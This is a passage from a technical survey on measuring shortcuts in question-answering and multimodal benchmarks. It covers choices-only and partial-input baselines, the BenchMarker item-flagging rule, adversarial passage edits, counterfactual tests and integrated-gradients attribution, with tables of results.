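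They then asked the models about each option separately, so that the models could not compare options. A model that called *m* options correct, including the right one, earned 1/*m* points. It earned nothing if it rejected the right option but accepted another, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they had been comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time, so cues within single endings may have been enough for those models.

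Finally, each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering from the options directly. The researchers read 50 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 reached the right option this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42 percent of these questions had the same meaning as the original. Answerable questions that differed from the original were little help in finding the right option. In another sample, a person who answered such questions from LLaMA-2 scored 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected by chance.

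### Reasoning models and what their traces contain

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models. They tested each model on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA (a set of graduate-level questions), with and without the question shown, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. The table gives choices-only accuracy for six of the other models.

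| Model | ARC, direct (%) | ARC, reasoning (%) | MMLU, direct (%) | MMLU, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they did not. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered directly scored about the same with and without the question. Reasoning helped these models more when they had the question.

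These scores depend on the prompt, as no-image scores do. The researchers told models to use any strategy necessary. With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ARC score with reasoning fell from 53.5 to 49.1 percent. Such drops occurred mainly because models declined to answer, so a choices-only prompt should tell the model to guess.

The models' reasoning traces, the text they write before answering, give some idea of how they chose. One researcher sorted 180 traces from three models on ARC by strategy, and a second researcher checked 20 of them and agreed on 93 percent of the labels. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, noted what the options had in common or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the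 right option, its guess matched the original question in 83 percent of cases on ARC and 77 percent on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched in 9 and 13 percent of cases.

### Skill or a flawed item

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that a benchmark is not always flawed when a model answers correctly from the choices alone. If a model infers from the choices "oil, coal, trees, aluminium" that the question is about renewable resources, and knows that trees are renewable, it has the knowledge that the item tests.

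This is plausible, but the contrast between 83 and 9 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that chooses a wrong option has usually guessed a question which that option answers, and that question is very unlikely to match the original. The 83 percent is more informative because one option could answer many questions. Even so, a model might pick trees because they are the only living thing on the list and then write a question to fit. ARC and MMLU are also old enough that the models may have seen the items in training, so some of the "inferred" questions may be remembered, although none matched the original word for word.

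The researchers checked whether the traces were informative. More than 90 percent of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen. When the researchers planted a cue, such as a duplicate of the right answer, the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. But a trace can agree with an answer without having produced it. The paper also reports that shallow cues and inconsistent reasoning predict failure, which would suggest that successes depend little on shallow cues. Its regressions support that prediction only for shallow cues on ARC (*p* = 0.002). For inconsistent reasoning on ARC, *p* is 0.067, and neither predicts failure on MMLU.

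Changing an item is a better test of whether a cue matters. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle. This is only one item, but anyone who suspects a cue in their own items can run the same test.

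Training a classifier on the options alone gives further evidence of flawed items. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose the right option without the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the model scored 41 percent after training, compared with 23 percent when only prompted. Training could have taught the model to guess better in general, but it also let the model learn how this benchmark's wrong options, many of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, differ from the right ones.

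A model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with 820 questions selected from six commonsense datasets to expose over-reliance on the options. None of the 12 models showed over-reliance when also given the question.

### How BenchMarker flags an item

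Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turn the distinction between skill and shortcut into a rule for flagging items:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet receive only the options. Each reasons step by step, chooses an answer and guesses the question.
2. Another language model judges whether the guessed question has the same meaning as the real one.
3. The tool flags the item if the models choose correctly but their question does not match, with a majority vote across the three.

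Suppose the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, and the withheld question is about recycling. A model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut. If the model instead picks it after inferring a question about recycling, the tool treats the success as legitimate. On 271 items labelled by people, GPT-5 as the judge matched the human labels 82 percent of the time, while calling every item sound would have matched them 64 percent of the time.

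*BenchMarker* applies the rule to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It flags 23 percent of SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, and 31 percent of HellaSwag. The table compares its results with the choices-only scores of Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Flagged by BenchMarker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 50 | 83 | 6 |
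| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 31 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 34 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 12 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 12 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | not tested |

The two methods' results differ most on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In BenchMarker's test, the models chose the correct answer from the options alone on 83 percent of its items, but the tool flagged only 6 percent because the guessed question usually matched the real one. That 6 percent is probably too low. The tool also found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items online, so the models may have recognised the options and recalled the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) also reports that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. A decision tree cannot infer a question, so those items must contain strong surface cues. BenchMarker's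 rule can miss such cues because it estimates how a model solved an item, and the model may not have needed them.

When models had the question, flagged items were no easier than the others. Across the 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 73 percent on flagged items and 77 percent on the rest, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. This suggests that these shortcuts did not raise scores much. But flagged items may be harder for other reasons, such as unclear wording, which would hide any benefit from the shortcut.

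### TruthfulQA and HellaSwag after repairs

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has two options per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that they chose wrong answers similar in format and length to the right ones where possible. Chandak and colleagues' 83 percent accuracy is on this version, where chance is 50 percent. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of surface cues in answer texts, had to remove 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 answer pairs before its classifier's accuracy fell close to chance.

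On HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues either removed the beginning of the text or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler. About 68 percent of the models' predictions stayed the same, but this figure includes wrong answers, so it is not a measure of accuracy. Based on their breakdown, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92 percent with the beginning and 70 percent without it, so it retained about 67 percent of its accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

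The result also depends on how the model gives its answer. When the researchers chose the ending to which OLMo 2 32B assigned the highest average log-probability per token, it scored 87 percent with the text and 65 percent without it. When they showed it all four endings and asked it to pick one, it scored 86 percent with the text and 50 percent without it. The retained share is about 65 percent by the first method and 41 percent by the second, although the scores with the text were almost the same.

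GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues selected to reduce these problems. HellaSwag itself was built with adversarial filtering, which discards wrong endings that a model can easily detect. Without the text, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier did better, scoring 93 percent compared with 87 percent. A repair that lowers a prompted model's choices-only score may therefore leave cues that a trained model can learn.

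### Six video benchmarks

Multiple choice is also the standard format for questions about videos. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks, comparing its normal multiple-choice score with its score without the video and its score without the options. For answers given without the options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rated each answer against the correct option from 0 to 100, and a rating of at least 80 counted as correct.

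| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Best simple rule (%) | No video (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Free answers, by judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 63.2 / 54.0 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6 / 30.2 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 63.8 / 56.0 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 64.2 / 60.3 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 65.6 / 64.5 |
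| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 43.6 / 38.0 |

Without the video, the model's retained share averages 29 percent, ranging from 12 percent on Perception Test to about 45 percent on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos. The five simple rules, which use no model, pick the longest option, the shortest, the odd one out, the one most like the others, or the one that shares the most words with the question. The table gives the best of the five for each benchmark, which no one could have identified without the correct answers.

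The paper's "no question" test withholds both the question and the options, so it is not a choices-only baseline. The model sees the video and has to name a letter. Its chance-level score shows only that the letters themselves provide no cues to the answer, not that the options are free of them.

Piercy and colleagues also found that a scoring script can hide a shortcut. In one run without video, QBench-Video's official script scored the model's answers at 17.3 percent, while a more tolerant script scored the same answers at 50.8 percent. The official script rejected letters in parentheses, a format the model used for 562 of its 868 answers.

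### Why free answers score lower

On EgoSchema, the same model scored 80.6 percent with options and 22.6 or 30.2 percent without them, depending on the judge. Not all of this gap of 50 to 58 points comes from shortcuts, though lucky guesses explain little of it. If the model knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed evenly among five options on the rest, it would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, so a score of 80.6 percent would mean that it knew about 76 percent of the answers.

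Grading explains much more. Both judges gave the free answers an average rating of 58 out of 100, so many answers were partly right but fell short of the pass mark of 80. Across all the benchmarks and systems in the study, the average gap ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points depending on the pass mark. When another language model matched each free answer to the closest option, the EgoSchema score rose to 73.9 percent. The free answers therefore usually contained enough information to identify the right option, though the matching model may have helped by ruling out the others.

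The task also becomes harder without options. If the question is what a person in a video is doing and the reference answer is "preparing dough for bread", then "cooking" is true but too vague. Options would have shown the model how much detail to give. Grading cannot explain the whole gap between the two formats, because the gap also appears on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free answers a program can check reliably. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored much higher on MATH with options. Of the problems where the two formats gave different results, 85 percent were ones the model got right only with options.

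### Hiding the options until the end

Some video systems are agents that search a video in several steps before answering, and seeing the answer options could help them decide where to look. Piercy and colleagues introduced *option-delayed replay* to test this. The agent first searches with only the question, while the researchers save its state at every step. They then restore a saved state, reveal the options and let the agent continue. If they restore the last state, the agent can only use what it has already found to choose an option.

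They tested three agents on all six benchmarks, and in all 18 combinations, revealing the options only at the last step gave a score within 3.4 points of normal multiple choice. On EgoSchema, the agent Gaia scored 81.0 percent with the options from the start and 80.8 percent with them only at the end, compared with 18.2 or 24.2 percent for its free answers. So the agents gained little from having the options during the search, and most of the advantage of multiple choice came when they selected an answer.

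Delaying the options doesn't remove the cues in them. An agent that found nothing useful could still pick the option that stands out from the others, so the delayed score should be reported with a score obtained without the video. The agent can also reason about the options when it selects one, which may explain why the result differs from that of Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025). *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 language models on 15 text benchmarks. According to Piercy and colleagues, it found that reasoning after seeing the options inflated scores relative to free answers, while reasoning before seeing them did not.

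### Pooling the options of several questions

Free-form answers remove the options but make grading less certain. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep exact grading and make wrong options harder to eliminate. They take several questions about the same passage, image or video, pool all their options into one list and ask the model to assign an option to each question. With five four-option questions, the probability of guessing all five correctly falls from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

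On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 95.5 to 92.3 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 70.4 to 46.7 percent. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups, every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the longer list of options did not cause the drops.

Eltahir and colleagues call the drop the *elimination credit*, the part of the original score that came from ruling out a question's own wrong options. This interpretation holds only if no other option in the pool also answers the question, which they check with three screening models. It also holds only if a model either recognises the answer or doesn't. A model that is only fairly sure of the right answer can lose points when more plausible options compete with it, even if it never used elimination.

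## What a high or low baseline score shows

A partial-input baseline can only detect shortcuts in the part of the input it receives, so a low score does not show that a benchmark has no shortcuts. A high score also does not show that models with the full input rely on the shortcuts the baseline found, though people often draw both conclusions.

### Shortcuts that need both parts of the input

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give an artificial example based on SNLI. They put a code word (A, C or E) in each premise and another (B, D or F) in each hypothesis. Together, the two code words determine the label:

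| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A model that sees both code words can look up the answer and score 100 percent without understanding either sentence. In the simplest version, the dataset consists of only these nine pairs, and both partial-input baselines score at chance even though the dataset is trivially easy.

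Feng and colleagues also found a milder pattern of this kind in SNLI itself. A BERT model scored 70.1 percent from the hypothesis alone, 74.6 percent when it also received the last noun of the premise, and 88.3 percent with the full input. Adding the noun therefore reduced the hypothesis-only model's errors by 15 percent. In one item, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The model correctly predicted contradiction, probably because children in the training captions smile at cameras. A person who knew that the premises were photo captions might make the same guess, but the hypothesis and the noun don't establish what this boy was doing.

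Images can also contain shortcuts that a question-only baseline misses. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, studied 23 benchmarks of questions about images. Many that were meant to reduce reliance on the text had become easier to answer from the image alone. Anyone who tracked only the no-image score would have missed this and recorded an improvement.

### Matching the question to the passage

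SQuAD's question-only score is close to zero, but a system can find many of its answers by matching the question to the passage. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a rule that chooses a phrase of the type the question asks for and prefers one near words from the question. For example, one question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage names three buildings with dates in brackets, and the right answer is the date beside the church's name.

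One simple model infers the answer type from the question word, compares it with every phrase of up to ten words in the passage, and checks how many question words occur nearby. It had an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD. A recurrent network had an F1 of 58.2, which rose to 71.8 when passage words that also occurred in the question were marked. The finished version of this network, FastQA, reached 77.1, while the best single model on the leaderboard had 77.9.

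The researchers read 50 of FastQA's correct answers and found that the rule accounted for 44. This is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because a careful reader would give the same answers. The errors are stronger evidence, and the researchers attributed 35 of 55 to the rule. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan" instead of "Taoism".

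Answer type alone is rarely enough to identify the answer, so a model usually also needs the nearby words to choose between candidates. Sugawara and colleagues read 60 SQuAD questions and found only one plausible candidate in the passage for about 23 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones.

### Adding a misleading sentence

If a model looks for a phrase near the question's words, a sentence that contains those words and a wrong answer should mislead it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on SQuAD by adding a sentence to the end of each passage. They created the sentences in four steps:

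1. Change the question's meaning by replacing some words with antonyms or similar names. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of roughly the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
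4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The attack generated up to five sentences per question and used whichever one lowered the model's score most. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A second attack, tried on four of those models, used ten-word strings that were chosen by repeatedly querying the model and did not have to be grammatical. The average F1 fell to 6.7.

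People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary human mistakes. In a fairer comparison, which used one added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost about 29 on average. Under the original attack, 96.6 percent of the four main models' wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang call this weakness *overstability*: giving the same answer after the input changes in a way that should change the answer. The models treated a statement about NBC as if it still answered a question about ABC.

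All sixteen models predate BERT, so their scores are little guide to current systems. But the retraining experiment still shows that resisting a known attack is weak evidence that a model reads better. After training on similar added sentences, one model's F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When the researchers moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, it scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

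### Answering two-step questions in one step

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, and a reader is supposed to combine two of them. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the former name without first working out which animal the reserve protects.

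*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such skipping works. Its BERT model read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer, and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model could not combine paragraphs, yet its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard.

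People could also skip the step. On 200 *bridge questions*, in which one paragraph leads to the other, they scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without one of the two necessary paragraphs. The researchers examined 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 needed both steps. Another 35 were easy because the irrelevant paragraphs were poor decoys, 26 contained more clues than necessary, 8 had only one step to begin with, and 4 had faulty answers. On questions that compare two things, such as which of two authors was born first, the model did little better than chance unless one paragraph was enough.

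Choosing irrelevant paragraphs that were likely to mislead the model lowered its F1 from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on such paragraphs raised it to 60.1, so they made the task harder by less than it first seemed. When the model had to search all of Wikipedia, its F1 was 38.4, partly because the search often missed the necessary paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, adding the two necessary ones raised the F1 from 39.1 to 53.1.

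A question-only baseline cannot detect this shortcut either. Testing whether a benchmark requires a particular skill takes a baseline that lacks that skill. For HotpotQA, that baseline was a model that could not combine paragraphs.

### Full-input models that use the source anyway

A high baseline score shows that a model could succeed without the source, but a model trained on complete items may still have learned to use the source. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a student. A student who has to practise with half of each exercise missing will learn to exploit whatever clues remain, but might learn the task properly from complete exercises.

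Researchers tested RoBERTa, which scored 70 percent on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91 percent with both sentences. They took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment.

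A model that used only the hypothesis would usually repeat the old label and score close to zero. The table shows how the full-input RoBERTa did on the 50 edited items in each row.

| Original label | New label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
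| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

The average is about 73 percent, so RoBERTa was using the premise. It scored about the same on 300 edited items from a related task. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that high baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the source but don't prove it. They state that accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, but it was not in the third row. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause, and this cue may have outweighed the new premise. The edited items could also be harder overall, so the gap between 73 and 91 percent does not measure how much RoBERTa relied on cues.

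Because editing by hand is slow, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automate the test by replacing the source with one from a randomly chosen item. The new pair is usually unrelated, so the right response is "neutral" or "no answer". They test the items that the model originally gave a different response, try five replacements for each, and report how often the response changes. A high rate means that the model uses the source.

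When part of the input changed, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed their response about 98 percent of the time, while those trained on MultiNLI did so only 47 to 82 percent of the time. On VQA 2.0, a rebalanced version of VQA, the model BLIP changed its answer in 65 percent of cases when the image changed and 90 percent when the question did. Reliance on only part of the input therefore varies with the dataset, and it can increase while accuracy improves. When GPT-3 received nine solved MultiNLI examples instead of none, its accuracy rose from 53.7 to 77.4 percent, but the share of responses that changed fell from 92.9 to 62.0 percent.

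The SQuAD 2.0 result is less reassuring than it looks because a random passage shares few words with the question, so a model that only looks for matching words would also respond "no answer." Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also contrast the 98 percent with a question-only score of 98.5 percent on the same dataset. But they obtained that score by inserting the candidate answer into an unrelated passage, so a model could have found the answer by looking for the phrase that didn't belong.

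Anyone using this test should first check about 50 of the new pairs by hand. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI because "neutral" was the correct label for only 70 percent of its new pairs. SNLI's premises are all photo captions, so a hypothesis about a man often follows from or contradicts another caption about a man.

### How far a score can be inflated

Suppose a model scores 75 percent on a benchmark where half the items can be answered without the source. Call these items easy and the rest hard. If *e* is the share of easy items, *a* the model's accuracy on them and *h* its accuracy on the hard ones, the total score is

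*s* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *h*.

If the model answers every easy item correctly, then *a* = 1 and *h* = (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5, or 50 percent. The total score of 75 percent is then 25 points higher than the model's accuracy on items that need the source. If the model gets 90 percent of the easy items right, *h* is 60 percent, and if it is equally accurate on both kinds of item, *h* is 75 percent. The total score is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

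The baseline score is also higher than *e* because it includes lucky guesses. If the baseline model either knows an answer or guesses at random, then *e* = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *b* is its score and *c* is chance. With four options and a baseline of 50 percent, only a third of the items are easy, and *h* must be at least 62.5 percent for a total of 75 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 percent on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0 percent with them. With ten options per question, this gives an *e* of about 42 percent and an *h* of at least 59 percent. With the four options that Asadi and colleagues describe, *e* would be about 31 percent and *h* at least 65 percent.

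Subtracting the baseline from the full score does not show how much of the score comes from reading, though some people use it that way. The following two models show why. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard items, and a question-only model gets exactly the easy ones right.

| | Easy items correct | Hard items correct | Total score (%) | Total minus baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
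| Model A | 100 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |

Subtracting the baseline score gives 25 points for both models, but Model B is right on 75 percent of the items that need the source and Model A on only 50 percent. Subtraction also assumes that a model never uses the source for an easy item, although Model B may have used it every time.

The gap between a model's score and the question-only baseline can also overstate reading comprehension, since it includes everything the model gains from matching dates or nearby words. When the inputs are text and an image, a model can even beat both the text-only and image-only baselines without relating the two. For example, it could score each possible answer from the text alone, score it again from the image alone, and add the two scores. It would use more information than either baseline, but the image's contribution to an answer's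 score would be the same regardless of the text.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, check for this by replacing a trained model with its closest additive approximation. If *f*(*t*, *v*) is the model's score for text *t* and image *v*, the approximation is

*g*(*t*, *v*) = (average of *f* for *t* over all images) + (average of *f* for *v* over all texts) − (average of *f* over all pairs).

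They applied it to the best models on seven tasks that involve classifying images with text. On all but one task, the model and its approximation chose the same label more than 95 percent of the time on average. On the remaining task, the approximation's F1 was 2.4 points lower than the model's. The same calculation works for any model that assigns a score to each answer in a fixed set, though none of these seven tasks was question answering.

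### Splitting results by item

The difference between models A and B appears only when their results are split into easy and hard items, so a report should give a score for each group. Sugawara and colleagues did this for twelve datasets. They called a question hard if their model scored zero when given only the question's first two words, and if the answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. On SQuAD, 15.7 percent of the questions were hard. The model's F1 was 45.2 on these and 77.2 overall.

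A model can score below chance on hard questions if the same model was used to select them. On MCTest, Sugawara and colleagues classed questions as hard if their model got them wrong when it saw only two words of the question. Given the full questions, the model scored 4.3 percent on this set, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because it barely used the remaining words. Using a different model to make the split avoids much of this problem.

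Some questions are hard because they are faulty. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset. In SQuAD, 13 percent of the hard questions were ambiguous, compared with 3 percent of the easy ones. In the easier part of ARC, which they paired with textbook passages, 30 percent of the hard questions could not be answered from the passage, compared with 3 percent of the easy ones. People should therefore answer a sample of the hard questions before anyone blames a low score on the model.

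A simple question is easier with or without the source, so a higher score on easy items doesn't prove a shortcut either. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that models did much better on items they could also answer from the options alone, but no better on items that the tool flagged as having a shortcut. The estimated inflation therefore depends on whether items are grouped only by a model's success or also by how it succeeded.

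### Whether out-of-distribution tests reveal shortcuts

Another common check is to test a model on a different dataset, on the assumption that its shortcuts will stop working there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this assumption with ten models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded ones. They measured reliance on five shortcuts:

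- *shared words*: the answer contains words from the question;
- *question-word distance*: the answer is close to words from the question;
- *keyword match*: rare words from the question match the answer;
- *answer length*: the answer has a typical number of words;
- *entity match*: the answer is the first name, place or date of the type the question asks for.

For each shortcut, one study split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, then measured the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. Answer length had the largest effect, with drops of 10 to 17 percent. Question-word distance, which Jia and Liang had exploited eight years earlier, was next, with drops of 4 to 12 percent.

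They then ranked the models by their average reliance on the shortcuts and, separately, by accuracy on each of five other datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the fraction of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. The last column of the table shows the average drop for a RoBERTa-Large model trained on each dataset instead of SQuAD and tested for the same shortcuts.

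| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (same distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Model rankings on TriviaQA agree with the shortcut ranking on about 90 percent of pairs, while those on Natural Questions agree on about 55 percent, little better than chance. For example, T5-Large did best on Natural Questions, but its average drop was 4.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the model least reliant on shortcuts. SQuAD's own validation set was more informative than either SearchQA or Natural Questions.

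One reason is that datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, so a shortcut learned from SQuAD may also work on those two datasets. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best of the five for ranking models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formatting of the passages in SearchQA and Natural Questions affected those scores.

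With only ten models, the smaller differences in τ mean little. Questions that a shortcut cannot solve may also be harder for other reasons, so a drop in accuracy on them may not be due only to reliance on the shortcut. A stronger model also tends to have both a smaller drop and a higher score on other datasets, which could explain some of the agreement between the two measures. Still, an out-of-distribution score is evidence about a shortcut only if someone has checked that the shortcut fails on the new dataset.

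### What a benchmark report should state

A low baseline score supports the claim that one model, trained or prompted in a particular way, found few usable patterns in the input it received. A high score supports the claim that a model can get that many items right without the rest of the input. To say more about how a full-input model reached its score, a report should add the following to the three comparison scores recommended earlier (chance, the majority answer and the full-input score):

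- the input removed, the method of removing it, the baseline model, and whether it was retrained;
- a separate baseline for each part of the input, and one that lacks the skill the benchmark is meant to test;
- the full-input model's accuracy on the items the baseline got right and on those it got wrong, with the number of items in each group and the model used for the split;
- the share of a sample of hard items that people could answer;
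- how often the full-input model gives the new correct answer after someone edits the source to change it;
- for any out-of-distribution test, the shortcuts that no longer work on it and the evidence for this.

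## Finding which question words a model relies on

A model that returns the only date in a passage whenever it receives the word "When" uses the source but hardly uses the question. A passage-only baseline measures how far a model can get with no question at all. It cannot show which words the answers depend on when the whole question is present, or whether those words are the ones that ought to matter. Finding out takes four steps:

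1. For each question, estimate how much each word contributed to the model's answer.
2. Rank the words by how often they have the highest attribution across the benchmark.
3. Delete all but the top few words from every question, score the model again, and plot accuracy against the number of words kept, starting from zero.
4. In complete questions, change words that should alter the answer and count how often it stays the same. Then add words that should make no difference and count how often the answer changes.

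The attributions only suggest which words matter, so the deletions and changes test whether they do. The first part of step 4 tests for overstability by editing the question, whereas Jia and Liang found it by editing passages.

### Integrated gradients

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied this procedure to questions about images, tables and text. They calculated the attributions with *integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the real input with an uninformative reference input, such as an empty question. The calculation moves in a straight line from the reference to the real input. At each point it takes the gradient, which is how fast the model's output rises as one input value rises. The attribution of input value *i* is

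IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα,

where *F* is the probability the model gives to its answer, *x* is the real input, *x′* is the reference and α is the fraction of the distance covered.

Suppose a question has only two words, "colour" and "van". Let *x*₁ be 1 if "colour" is present and 0 if it is absent, let *x*₂ do the same for "van", and let the model's probability for "white" be

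*F* = *x*₁(0.8 + 0.2*x*₂).

The probability is 0 with neither word or with "van" alone, 0.8 with "colour" alone, and 1 with both. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both values equal α. The gradient is 0.8 + 0.2α for "colour" and 0.2α for "van". Averaging these along the line gives attributions of 0.9 for "colour" and 0.1 for "van". In a real network, each word is represented by a long list of numbers, and its attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers.

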